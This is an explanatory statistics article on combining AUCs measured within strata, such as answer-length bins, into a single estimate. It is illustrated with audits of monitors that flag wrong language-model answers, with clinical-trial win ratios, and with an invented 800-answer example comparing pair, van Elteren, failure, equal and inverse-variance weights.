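# Combining AUCs measured within strata into one estimate with a confidence interval

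## What does a within-stratum AUC measure, and why can it differ from the overall AUC?

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a numerical score separates bad cases from good ones. People use it to evaluate medical tests, credit scores, and AI monitors, which are scores that should be high when an AI system has done something wrong. An AUC of 1 means that every bad case scores higher than every good case. Random scores have an AUC of about 0.5, and a lower AUC means that good cases tend to score higher than bad ones.

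A monitor can have a high AUC just because its score rises with answer length. Language models often write longer answers when they are wrong, so such a score will place many wrong answers above right ones even if it carries no other information. Auditors commonly correct for this by stratifying, which means sorting the cases into groups of similar length, computing the AUC within each group and averaging the results. This average measures how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones of similar length, while the overall AUC also compares answers of very different lengths, so the two can differ greatly.

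A *failure* is a labeled case in which the AI system did what the monitor should catch, such as giving a false answer, and a *non-failure* is a labeled case in which it did not. There are m failures and n non-failures. The *monitor* is the new score being audited, with higher values indicating that failure is more likely. A *baseline score* is a simple or already available predictor of failure, such as response length. A *stratum* is a group of cases with equal or similar values of the baseline score, or of another variable the auditor wants to hold fixed.

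### Counting pairs

AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To use a monitor as an alarm, someone picks a cutoff and flags every case that scores above it. At each cutoff, the monitor flags some share of the failures (the true positive rate) and some share of the non-failures (the false positive rate). The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff.

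An equivalent definition does without cutoffs, and it is the useful one for stratification. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting one half. In a sample, this is a matter of counting. Write $X_i$ for the monitor's score on failure i and $Y_j$ for its score on non-failure j. Then

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbf{1}(X_i>Y_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(X_i=Y_j)\Big].$$

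The double sum is the Mann-Whitney statistic U, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another. The AUC is U divided by the number of pairs.

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) includes a small dataset of three failures, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three non-failures, with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. A 1 in the table marks a correctly ordered pair.

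| Failure's score | Against 0.7 | Against 0.4 | Against 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.889. Ranks give the same count. When we rank all six scores from lowest to highest, the failures have ranks 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 14. Subtracting 6, the smallest possible rank sum for three cases, gives U = 8.

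This count depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking logarithms doesn't change it. It is also taken over pairs rather than individual cases, so averaging the AUCs of several groups does not give the AUC of the whole.

### Splitting the pairs

Sudjianto and Liu's six cases come from two clusters. One cluster contains the failures at 0.9 and 0.8 and the non-failure at 0.4. The other contains the failure at 0.6 and the non-failures at 0.7 and 0.3. Four of the nine pairs are within a cluster, and three of those are in the right order. The other five pairs are between clusters, and all are in the right order. The only misordered pair is in the second cluster, which has an AUC of 0.5, but the overall AUC of 0.889 doesn't show this.

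The same bookkeeping works for any number of strata. Every failure belongs to exactly one stratum and so does every non-failure, so each pair has exactly one address: the stratum of its failure and the stratum of its non-failure. Let stratum k hold $m_k$ failures and $n_k$ non-failures, and let $A_{jk}$ be the share of correctly ordered pairs when the failure comes from stratum j and the non-failure from stratum k. There are $m_j n_k$ such pairs, and adding up the correct ones over all addresses gives

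$$mn\cdot\text{AUC}=\sum_j\sum_k m_j\,n_k\,A_{jk}.$$

The terms with j = k are the within-stratum AUCs. Gathering them on one side and the cross terms on the other gives a weighted average of two numbers:

$$\text{AUC}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{between}},\qquad w=\frac{\sum_k m_k n_k}{mn}.$$

Here w is the share of all pairs whose members come from the same stratum. $A_{\text{within}}$ is the share of those pairs that the monitor orders correctly, which equals the average of the stratum AUCs weighted by their numbers of pairs. Auditors can choose other weights, but this changes what the average estimates. $A_{\text{between}}$ is the share of pairs from different strata that the monitor orders correctly. Kallus and Zhou (2019) stated the identity for demographic groups in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, before Sudjianto and Liu presented their theorem as the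 first formal decomposition of this kind.

With K strata of equal size, the weight w is at most 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when the share of failures is the same in every stratum. With ten such strata, for example, at most a tenth of the pairs compare cases from the same stratum. The overall AUC therefore depends mostly on how the monitor orders cases from different strata, and a monitor can order those cases well just by tracking a baseline score such as length.

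### A constructed audit of 800 answers

In an invented example, an auditor has 800 labeled answers from a language model, 160 of them failures. The auditor sorts the answers by length, cuts the list into four strata of 200, and computes the monitor's AUC in each.

| Stratum | Failures | Non-failures | Pairs | Monitor's AUC | Correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 5 | 195 | 975 | 0.80 | 780 |
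| 2 | 15 | 185 | 2,775 | 0.70 | 1,942.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 160 | 6,400 | 0.65 | 4,160 |
| 4 (longest) | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.55 | 5,500 |
| All within-stratum pairs | 160 | 640 | 20,150 | 0.615 | 12,382.5 |

The failure rate rises from 2.5% among the shortest answers to 50% among the longest, so length is a strong baseline here. The monitor does well on short answers, where failures are rare, but is barely better than chance in the longest stratum, which holds 100 of the 160 failures. Weighting each stratum's AUC by its number of failure/non-failure pairs gives a combined AUC of 0.615.

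The 160 failures and 640 non-failures form 102,400 pairs, and only 20,150 of them, or 19.7%, lie within strata. The four stratum AUCs put hardly any constraint on how the monitor ranks the other 82,250 pairs, which are between strata. Suppose the monitor scores every answer in a longer stratum above every answer in a shorter one. It then ranks a between-stratum pair correctly exactly when the failure is in the longer stratum.

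| Kind of pair | Number | Monitor orders correctly | Stratum label alone orders correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stratum | 20,150 | 12,382.5 | 10,075 (all ties) |
| Failure in the longer stratum | 72,125 | 72,125 | 72,125 |
| Failure in the shorter stratum | 10,125 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 102,400 | 84,507.5 | 82,200 |
| AUC | | 0.825 | 0.803 |

The monitor's overall AUC is 0.825, which many developers would be pleased to report. The last column belongs to a "monitor" that consists of nothing except the stratum number, a quantity anyone can get from a word count. Its AUC is 0.803. The 0.825 and the 0.615 describe the same monitor on the same 800 answers. The overall figure is high because 80.3% of the pairs are between strata, and on those pairs the monitor's AUC is 0.877, all of which it would owe to length. (That the share of between-stratum pairs and the label's AUC both come to 0.803 is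 a coincidence.)

The overall AUC can change while the four stratum AUCs stay the same, because it also depends on how the monitor orders the between-stratum pairs. The overall AUC would be 0.523 if the monitor ordered those pairs no better than chance, and 0.220 if it put the strata in exactly the reverse order.

Overall and within-stratum AUCs can therefore disagree about which of two monitors is better. Using the stratum label alone as the score gives an AUC of 0.803 overall and 0.5 within strata, while the monitor with chance-level ordering between strata has 0.523 overall and 0.615 within. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when groups are merged. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022) describe a similar effect in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, where one group of items can rank lower than another for every user and still have the better average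 position across users.

### When the overall AUC is too high and when it is too low

Biostatisticians know this problem from studies run in several hospitals. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, construct an example in which a medical marker separates sick from healthy people equally well in two centers, but healthy people have higher values in one center than in the other. The ROC curve within each center stays the same whatever share of its people are sick, but the curve from the merged data changes. The merged curve looks better than the within-center curve when 36% of the people in the low-valued center and 83% in the high-valued center are sick, and worse when half of the people in each center are sick.

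Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, give a version with a continuous covariate that allows exact figures. In their example, a test result equals the covariate plus a constant plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.3, and the constant is 0.25 higher for sick people. Among people with the same covariate value, the AUC is then 0.72, whatever that value is. The covariate has a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group, and the AUC of the merged data depends on its averages:

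- With the same average in both groups, the merged AUC is 0.70. The covariate says nothing about disease and only adds noise to comparisons between people who differ in it.
- With the average 0.4 higher among the sick, the merged AUC is 0.91, because the covariate now predicts disease and the test result carries the covariate along.
- With the average 0.4 higher among the healthy, the merged AUC is 0.38. A useful test looks worse than useless.

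The second kind of error is the main risk for language model monitors, because wrong answers tend to be longer and many scores rise with length. The third kind can also occur, because a monitor that gives long answers lower scores will look weaker overall than it is among answers of similar length.

### Length and errors in language models

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests how strong a baseline length is by comparing it with detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. It uses three question-answering datasets (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD), each with roughly 3,600 to 4,150 questions, and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For each question, a model wrote one answer for grading and ten more samples for the detectors that need them. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers as correct, incorrect or refused, and refusals counted as hallucinations.

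Much earlier work labeled answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* shows that answers longer than 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) consistently fell below the usual ROUGE threshold, whether or not they were right. Length therefore predicts "failure" under ROUGE partly because of how the labels are made, so the comparison between length and the detectors uses the labels from GPT-4o-mini instead.

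Length compared well with the detectors. On Mistral, the average length of the ten samples had a mean AUC of 0.713 over the three datasets. Only semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they scatter, did better, at 0.732. The other four detectors ranged from 0.635 to 0.697. On Llama, average length was further behind, at 0.721 against 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's words were under its own predictions. But the standard deviation of the ten lengths reached 0.751, slightly above the 0.747 of Eigenscore, a detector that measures how consistent the model's internal states are across samples. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral.

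That correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't show what Eigenscore adds to length, because a score can correlate closely with length and still contain other useful information. These are all overall AUCs, so they show that length is a serious alternative to Eigenscore but don't isolate that other information. Isolating it requires comparing answers of similar length.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, do so for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH, SuperGPQA and TriviaQA) and had three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, answer each question three times with different seeds. On every benchmark, the median trace was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, by a factor of 1.33 to 4.79. For each combination of model, benchmark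 and seed, they sorted the outputs by token count into ten bins of about 100, computed the AUC in each bin and averaged the ten AUCs, weighted by bin size. The table gives AUCs in percent, averaged over all these combinations, for some of the scores they tested.

| Score | What it uses | Overall AUC | Change under length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation length | Number of tokens | 68.6 | −16.2 |
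| TokUR | Effect of small random changes to the model's weights | 69.6 | −9.4 |
| SentenceSAR | Likelihood and similarity of ten sampled answers | 63.7 | −5.9 |
| Feature-Gaps | Direction in internal states, fitted on labeled data | 68.8 | −5.5 |
| Maximum entropy | Most uncertain single token | 67.7 | −5.0 |
| Semantic entropy | Scatter of ten sampled answers by meaning | 67.8 | −1.8 |
| Predictive entropy | Average uncertainty per token | 67.3 | −1.5 |
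| U-Lens (the researchers' own) | Internal signs of doubt, times predictive entropy | 71.1 | −1.8 |

With length controlled, the AUC of length itself drops from 68.6% to 52.4%, as it should. The remaining 2.4 points above chance suggest that answers within a bin still vary in length and that the longer ones still fail a little more often. TokUR had the second-highest overall AUC of the 13 scores, more than two points ahead of predictive entropy, but after length control its AUC is about 60%, more than five points below predictive entropy's. Someone who chose TokUR for its overall AUC would have run five passes through the model for a score that in large part measures length.

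AUC can also rise under length control, as it does for U-Lens on Magistral, from 65.7% to 68.3%. An experiment by Braun and colleagues suggests a possible reason. They took 24 short factual questions, held Gemma 4's answer fixed and padded the reasoning before it with sequences of counting numbers. Scores that add up a quantity over tokens, such as TokUR, grew with the padding, while scores that average over tokens, such as predictive entropy, fell toward the low value typical of counting. If long reasoning dilutes an average in a similar way on real questions, long wrong answers get scores that are too low relative to short right ones, which lowers the overall AUC. U-Lens includes such an average, but nobody has shown that dilution explains the Magistral result.

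### What a within-stratum AUC leaves out

A good within-stratum AUC is evidence that the monitor's ranking does not come only from the variable the auditor held fixed, but it does not show what else the ranking depends on. Answers of equal length still differ in topic, difficulty and style, so a monitor that only detects olympiad mathematics could rank failures well inside every length stratum. For this reason, Braun and colleagues describe their length-matched comparison as observational, and they ran the padding experiment because it changes length while the question and the answer stay fixed. That experiment tests only whether length affects a score, not which feature of an answer a successful monitor uses.

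A low within-stratum AUC means that the monitor does little to separate failures from successes among answers of similar length. It doesn't show that the overall AUC came only from the length shortcut. If difficulty with a problem makes a model both write longer answers and fail more often, then length is a sign of the difficulty the monitor should detect. Holding length fixed removes part of that real signal along with the shortcut.

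The within-stratum AUC is also a poor guide to how many failures a monitor will catch in use. If reviewers in the constructed audit read the 200 highest-scoring answers, they read exactly the stratum with the longest answers, because the monitor ranks it on top, and they find 100 of the 160 failures. They would find the same 100 if the monitor's AUC in that stratum were 0.95 instead of 0.55, or if they sorted the answers by length. The within-stratum ranking would strongly affect how many failures they found if they instead read the top 50 answers from each stratum.

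Which of these situations applies depends on how people act on the score. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) studied a model that predicts death after brain injury, using data on 2,081 patients in 35 European hospitals. They argue that the within-hospital AUC is the relevant one when a hospital decides which of its own patients to treat. A monitor with one alarm threshold for all answers is a different case, because the same cutoff falls at a different point in each stratum's score distribution. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) makes this point about comparing a model's AUC across demographic groups, where each group's AUC weights the cutoffs differently but a policy such as detaining everyone who scores above 7 uses only one.

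A within-group AUC omits pairs of people from different groups, so it can miss disparities in how a score ranks those pairs. Kallus and Zhou found such a disparity in a risk score they trained on data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. High scores were for people who did not reoffend. The within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701). But the probability that the score ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a white defendant who reoffended violently was 0.604. With the groups exchanged, the probability was 0.813.

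Janes and colleagues consider the covariate-adjusted AUC clinically irrelevant because no doctor has to say which of two patients is the sick one. The same objection applies to the overall AUC. They prefer to report the share of cases detected at a fixed false positive rate within each level of the covariate. A within-stratum AUC also doesn't measure how much combining the monitor with the baseline improves prediction. Kerr and Pepe (2011), in *Joint modeling, covariate adjustment, and interaction*, show that adjusting for existing predictors is equivalent to modeling risk jointly with them only under specific conditions.

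## How should the strata be weighted, and what does each choice estimate?

In the constructed audit, the monitor's AUC falls from 0.80 among the shortest answers to 0.55 among the longest. To report one number, the auditor has to average the four stratum AUCs, and any average gives each stratum a weight. A *pooled within-stratum AUC* has the form

$$\hat A=\sum_k w_k A_k,\qquad w_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1,$$

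where $A_k$ is the AUC in stratum k. Each set of weights has its own *estimand*, the population quantity that the average approaches as the sample grows.

Six schemes are common. In the table, $N_k=m_k+n_k$ is the size of stratum k, and $v_k$ is the estimated sampling variance of its AUC.

| Weights | Proportional to | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | $m_k n_k$ | Probability that a random failure outranks a random non-failure, given that they share a stratum |
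| Van Elteren | $m_k n_k/(N_k+1)$ | Average AUC over failures, with each failure counting less where failures are common |
| Failure | $m_k$ | Probability that a random failure outranks a random non-failure from its own stratum |
| Equal | 1 | Plain mean of the stratum AUCs |
| Inverse-variance | $1/v_k$ | The common AUC, if all strata share one |
| Target population | $q_k$, set by the auditor | Average AUC over a stated mix of strata |

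All but the last follow from the audit's own data. They divide the weight among the four strata like this:

| Weights | Stratum 1 (AUC 0.80) | Stratum 2 (0.70) | Stratum 3 (0.65) | Stratum 4 (0.55) | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, van Elteren | 4.8% | 13.8% | 31.8% | 49.6% | 0.615 |
| Failure | 3.1% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 0.597 |
| Equal | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.675 |
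| Inverse-variance | 5.7% | 13.5% | 31.3% | 49.5% | 0.616 |

### Pair weights and van Elteren weights

Unlike the other weights, pair weights give the within-stratum term in the decomposition of the overall AUC. The length-controlled AUROC, a measure for language-model scores, uses them. A stratum with no failures has no pairs, so its weight is zero.

The drawback is that the number of pairs grows with the square of a stratum's size. Suppose one stratum has 100 cases and another has 400, and a fifth of the cases in each are failures. The small stratum has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs and the large one has 80 × 320 = 25,600. The large stratum has four times as many cases but gets sixteen times the weight. If the monitor's AUC is 0.75 in the small stratum and 0.60 in the large one, the pair-weighted average is 0.609.

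White and Rapsomaniki (2014), in *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data*, describe the same effect for a continuous covariate. They studied the C-index, which is related to the AUC and measures how well a risk score predicts which of two people will have an event first. Their adjusted version compares only people with the same value of a covariate, such as age. If f(z) is the density of people at age z, matched pairs occur in proportion to f(z)², so common ages count for more than their share of the population. They also defined a version that weights each age by f(z). In one simulation, two thirds of the people were in their fifties and the rest in their forties, so squaring changed the ratio of the groups' weights from 2:1 to 4:1. The biomarker also varied more in the older group. The two estimands differed slightly, by up to 0.014, and would have been equal if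 the C-index had been the same at every age.

Van Elteren weights are named after a stratified rank test published in 1960. They divide the number of pairs by the stratum size plus one, so for a given class balance, a stratum's weight grows roughly in proportion to its size instead of the square of its size. In the two-stratum example, the large stratum then has about four times the weight of the small one, and the average is 0.630. If all strata have the same size, the divisor cancels, and van Elteren and pair weights give identical results. Both give 0.615 in the audit because every stratum there has 200 answers.

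The divisor comes from the variance of a stratum's AUC when the monitor ranks cases at random, so these weights give the most precise combined estimate for a monitor near chance level. *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (Gasparyan, Folkvaljon and colleagues, 2019) uses them for clinical trials, where the AUC is called the win probability. It is the chance that a random treated patient does better than a random control patient, with ties counting one half.

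Van Elteren weights are easier to justify by their precision than by what they estimate. Each stratum's weight is its number of failures, $m_k$, times $n_k/(N_k+1)$, which is almost exactly its share of non-failures. A failure therefore counts less in strata where failures are more common. In the audit, each failure counts 0.97 among the shortest answers and 0.50 among the longest. Few auditors would choose this discount. It hardly matters when failures are rare in every stratum, because van Elteren weights are then nearly the same as failure weights.

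SAS's *The NPAR1WAY Procedure*, a manual for rank tests in a commercial statistics package, lists two options for weighting strata: weights of 1/(n+1), which give the van Elteren test, and equal weights of 1. Both multiply the strata's rank statistics, not their AUCs, so the label "equal" can mislead. The failures' rank sum in a stratum differs from its chance value by $m_k n_k(A_k-\tfrac12)$, so equal weights on the rank sums weight each AUC by $m_k n_k$, the stratum's number of pairs.

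### Failure weights and the covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Failure weights correspond to a particular way of using a monitor. Suppose the auditor sets a separate alarm threshold in each stratum, so that the monitor flags the same share t of the non-failures everywhere. In stratum k the monitor then catches some share of the failures, which is the height of that stratum's ROC curve at t. Adding up the caught failures and dividing by all m failures gives

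$$\text{AROC}(t)=\sum_k \frac{m_k}{m}\,\text{ROC}_k(t).$$

*Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) introduced this curve. Counting the failures caught determines the weights $m_k/m$, so they are not an extra choice. The area under the curve is the average of the stratum AUCs with these weights, and it is 0.597 in the audit.

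The main example is prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. Older men tend to have higher PSA levels, so a single cutoff produces far more false positives among them. Age-specific cutoffs keep the false positive rate the same across ages, and the adjusted curve describes how well those cutoffs work.

In the constructed audit, thresholds with a false positive rate of 10% in every stratum would flag about 64 of the 640 non-failures. The stratum AUCs don't determine how many failures the monitor would catch, because ROC curves of different shapes can have the same area. If the scores in each stratum were normally distributed with equal spread for failures and non-failures, the monitor would catch about 46%, 29%, 23% and 13% of the failures in the four strata, or about 29 of the 160 failures (18%) overall.

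Janes and colleagues show that the area can also be computed as the mean *placement value* of all the failures. A failure's placement value is the share of non-failures in its own stratum that it outranks, with ties counting one half. For example, a failure that scores above 150 of the 195 non-failures in the shortest stratum has a placement value of 0.77. They illustrate the method with a newborn hearing test, using data on about 5,000 ears, of which roughly 150 were impaired. After adjustment for age and sex, the area was 0.629, and the test detected 35% of the impaired ears at a false positive rate of 20%.

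Failure weights also help when labels are hard to obtain. Janes and Pepe note that the adjusted curve stays the same if investigators sample controls at different rates for different covariate values, as long as the sampling is random within each value. An auditor could therefore label only 100 non-failures from each length stratum instead of all of them. If the stratum AUCs stayed the same, the failure-weighted average would still be 0.597. The sampling alone would change the other two averages, with no change in the monitor. The pair-weighted average would fall from 0.615 to 0.597, because pair weights are proportional to $m_k$ when every stratum has the same number of non-failures, and the Van Elteren average would change to 0.612.

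This protection applies only to the non-failures. If the auditor deliberately looks for failures among short answers, the sample can no longer be used to estimate how failures are distributed over the strata, and the weights must come from another source.

The scheme's main weakness is that its weights depend on how failures are distributed across strata. The stratum with the longest answers gets 62.5% of the weight because it contains 62.5% of the failures. If developers fixed half of those failures, the pooled AUC would rise even if the monitor ranked answers within each stratum as well as before. The link to caught failures also holds only if each stratum has its own threshold.

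### Equal weights and target populations

Equal weights make sense when each stratum matters in its own right. For example, an auditor whose strata are ten languages may want the monitor's performance averaged equally across languages, regardless of how many failures each language contains.

Length strata are different because the auditor draws the boundaries. Cutting the longest stratum in two would raise the weight of long answers from one quarter of the total to two fifths, even though their share of the failures would not change.

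Equal weights also make the average noisier. The shortest stratum in the audit has five failures. If one of them moved from the top of its stratum's ranking to the bottom, the stratum's AUC would drop by 0.20, the equal-weighted average by 0.05, and the pair-weighted average by about 0.01. The sampling variance of the equal-weighted average is about 1.9 times that of the inverse-variance-weighted average.

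Target-population weights are each stratum's share of a stated mix of cases. Suppose that in deployment 40% of answers would fall in the shortest stratum, 30% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the longest. Weighting by these shares gives a pooled AUC of 0.715. But the auditor may care about the mix of failures in deployment instead. If each stratum's failure rate is the same as in the audit, the shares of failures are about 8%, 18%, 33% and 41%, and weighting by them gives 0.631. Both targets are legitimate, so "weighted to match deployment" is an incomplete description unless it specifies answers or failures.

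Trial statisticians use similar schemes. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* (2026) weights each stratum by its share of the sample. In *The stratified win statistics (win ratio, win odds, and net benefit)*, Dong, Hoaglin and colleagues list weighting by number of subjects, by number of events, and equally. In the constructed audit, weighting by stratum size is the same as equal weighting and gives 0.675. The length-matched AUCs of Braun and colleagues are also close to equal-weighted because their bins were nearly equal in size.

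A fixed target makes audits comparable. If two audits with different samples use the same shares $q_k$, a difference between their pooled AUCs can't come from the weights. However, a stratum with a large weight may have too little data for a precise AUC estimate. If a stratum has 40% of deployment traffic but no labeled failures, its AUC can't be estimated, and the auditor can't drop the stratum without changing the target.

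### Why inverse-variance weights break

Meta-analyses often weight each study's result by the inverse of its variance. If all strata have the same true AUC and the variances are known, these weights give the most precise weighted average. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates each stratum's standard error from only its AUC and the numbers of positives and negatives. In the audit, the four standard errors are 0.120, 0.078, 0.051 and 0.041. The inverse-variance average is 0.616, almost the same as the pair-weighted average.

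But the auditor has to estimate the variances, and the estimates depend on the AUCs. Suppose the five failures in the shortest stratum had all scored above all 195 non-failures. The observed AUC would be 1, and the formula would give a variance of zero, so inverse weighting would require dividing by zero. If the software adds a tiny constant to avoid the error, nearly all of the weight goes to this stratum and the pooled AUC comes out close to 1, regardless of how the other 155 failures scored. On the same data, pair weights would give 0.624 and failure weights 0.603.

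The problem also occurs when the AUC is below 1. If the AUC in the stratum with five failures is 0.98, its estimated standard error falls from 0.120 to 0.044 and its weight rises from 6% to 31%. The inverse-variance average rises to 0.720, while the pair-weighted average would be 0.623. A small stratum that has a very high AUC by chance gets more weight because its estimated standard error is smaller, which biases the average upward. Van Elteren weights avoid this because their variance formula assumes a random ranking and uses only the counts.

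If the true AUCs differ between strata, the inverse-variance average estimates a quantity that depends on how many cases the auditor labeled in each stratum. That quantity doesn't describe any population someone would specify in advance.

Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Stratified win ratio*, compared weighting schemes on simulated clinical trials. The win ratio compares every treated patient with every control patient, starting with the most serious outcome, and divides the treated patients' wins by their losses, leaving out ties. Dong and colleagues proposed dividing each stratum's wins and losses by the stratum's size before adding them up, which is van Elteren weighting without the "plus one". Their "unweighted" version adds up the raw wins and losses, so it corresponds to pair weights.

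The first simulation had 5,000 trials, each with three strata of 100, 150 and 75 patients per arm. The median win ratio was 2.64 in the first and third strata but only 1.25 in the second, which was the largest. The pooled medians were 1.78 with the proposed weights, 1.76 with inverse-variance weights and 1.62 for the unweighted version. The unweighted median is lower because that version gives the largest stratum more weight. In one of the trials, that stratum had 71.7% of the weight in the unweighted version and 60.8% in the proposed one.

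For sparse data, the paper simulated trials with five strata, each with 15 to 30 patients per arm, for a total of 110 per arm. In the control arm, 30% of patients had the least serious event and 10% had each of the two more serious ones. The corresponding rates in the treatment arm were 5% to 15% and 5% to 10%. The paper reports two of these trials in detail, one with similar strata and one with strata that differ.

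| | Trial with similar strata | Trial with differing strata |
|---|---|---|
| Win ratios in the five strata | 2.49, 1.32, 1.68, 2.50, 1.42 | 3.86, 25.43, 2.27, 2.69, 1.04 |
| Proposed weights | 1.75 (1.05 to 2.92) | 3.08 (1.72 to 5.52) |
| Inverse-variance weights | 1.73 (1.04 to 2.88) | 3.34 (1.88 to 5.93) |
| Unweighted (pair weights) | 1.79 (1.05 to 3.04) | 3.33 (1.81 to 6.11) |

Dong, Qiu and colleagues recommend their own weights, particularly for sparse data, but the simulations only weakly support this. The sparse results in the table are single trials, and the researchers write that they could not assess bias because they had no way to simulate from a known true win ratio. The table shows that the schemes can disagree, but not which one is closest to the truth. The recommendation rests mostly on an analogy with the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, a stratified estimate that has long worked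 well on sparse tables.

The differences also look smaller on the AUC scale. The stratum with a win ratio of 25.43 had 178 wins, 7 losses and 440 ties, so its AUC is only 0.637. Converting all five strata this way gives a pooled AUC of 0.588 with the proposed weights and 0.592 with pair weights. The zero-variance problem shows the danger of inverse-variance weights for AUCs more clearly than these trials do.

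### When the strata disagree

If the monitor had the same true AUC in every stratum, all six schemes would have the same estimand, and their estimates would differ only through sampling noise. The choice of weights affects the estimand only when the true AUCs differ and the schemes weight the strata differently.

The choice of weights can have little effect even when results differ sizably between strata. Dong, Qiu and colleagues applied their method to CHARM, a program of three heart-failure trials with 7,599 patients, treating each trial as a stratum. The win ratios in the three trials were 1.187, 1.274 and 1.114. The pooled win ratio was 1.189 with the proposed weights, 1.190 with inverse-variance weights and 1.179 unweighted. The choice matters more in the constructed audit, because the monitor performs worst in the strata where the failures are concentrated.

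The most serious disagreement is in direction. Suppose the monitor's AUC among the longest answers were 0.35 instead of 0.55, so that it ranked failures there below non-failures more often than not. With the other three AUCs unchanged, the averages would be:

- 0.515 with pair or van Elteren weights, which looks like a monitor with almost no information
- 0.472 with failure weights, which looks like a monitor slightly worse than chance
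- 0.625 with equal weights, which looks like a modestly useful monitor

None of these averages can show that a monitor works on three strata and misleads on the fourth, because AUCs on opposite sides of 0.5 cancel in any average. Tests that use the average have the same weakness. Dong, Hoaglin and colleagues cite Lu Mao's result that a stratified win ratio test is guaranteed to detect an effect in large samples only if the effects in all strata are in the same direction.

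An auditor can test whether the strata differ by more than chance with Cochran's homogeneity test, which meta-analysts use widely. The test statistic is

$$Q=\sum_k \frac{(A_k-\hat A_{\text{IV}})^2}{v_k},$$

where $\hat A_{\text{IV}}$ is the inverse-variance average. If all K strata have the same true AUC and the strata are large, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. In the audit, the four strata contribute 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 2.6. Their sum is about 6.6 on 3 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.09.

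AUCs that range from 0.55 to 0.80 are therefore not significantly different at the 5% level. But the test has limited power here. If these four AUCs were the true ones, an audit of this size would reach significance only about 56% of the time. Dong, Qiu and colleagues warn that homogeneity tests tend to have low power. In one of their simulated trials, win ratios of 1.40, 2.85, 2.85 and 3.83 gave Q = 3.74 and a p-value of 0.29. They note that statisticians often recommend a 10% level instead, and at that level the audit's AUCs do differ significantly.

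The test also has the zero-variance problem, because Q divides by the same estimated variances. With five failures in a stratum, neither the variance nor the chi-squared approximation is reliable. A non-significant Q is therefore poor evidence that the monitor works equally well at all lengths, and an auditor shouldn't use it to decide whether to show the stratum results. Dong, Hoaglin and colleagues advise presenting those results next to the pooled figure whether or not Q is significant.

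### Does an average need a common AUC?

Some statisticians think a pooled AUC makes sense only if the true AUC is the same in every stratum. Others see it as an average of the stratum AUCs, which is well defined even if they differ. Statisticians have long had the same disagreement about the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference in clinical trials.

A risk difference is the share of treated patients who respond minus the share of control patients who respond. The Mantel-Haenszel method averages the risk differences from all strata, weighting each by the number of treated patients times the number of controls, divided by the stratum size. Van Elteren weights are the same except that they divide by the stratum size plus one.

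For a monitor that only flags or doesn't flag, averaging the stratum AUCs with Mantel-Haenszel weights gives exactly one half plus half of the Mantel-Haenszel risk difference. Gasparyan and colleagues show that for a yes/no outcome the win probability is ½ + (p − q)/2, where p and q are the shares of successes in the two groups. The monitor's AUC in a stratum has the same formula, with p as the share of failures it flags and q as the share of non-failures it flags.

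In *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator*, Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that the Mantel-Haenszel method does not need to assume that the risk difference is the same in every stratum. Traditionally, the method is seen as estimating a single risk difference shared by all strata, and they quote 2023 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describing the effect as "assumed to be constant across subgroups". They prove two results without this assumption.

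First, the estimator approaches the average of the stratum risk differences, weighted by the Mantel-Haenszel weights. This holds for a few large strata, many small ones, or a mixture of both. It also applies to a monitor that either flags or doesn't flag, with failures and non-failures replacing the two treatment groups.

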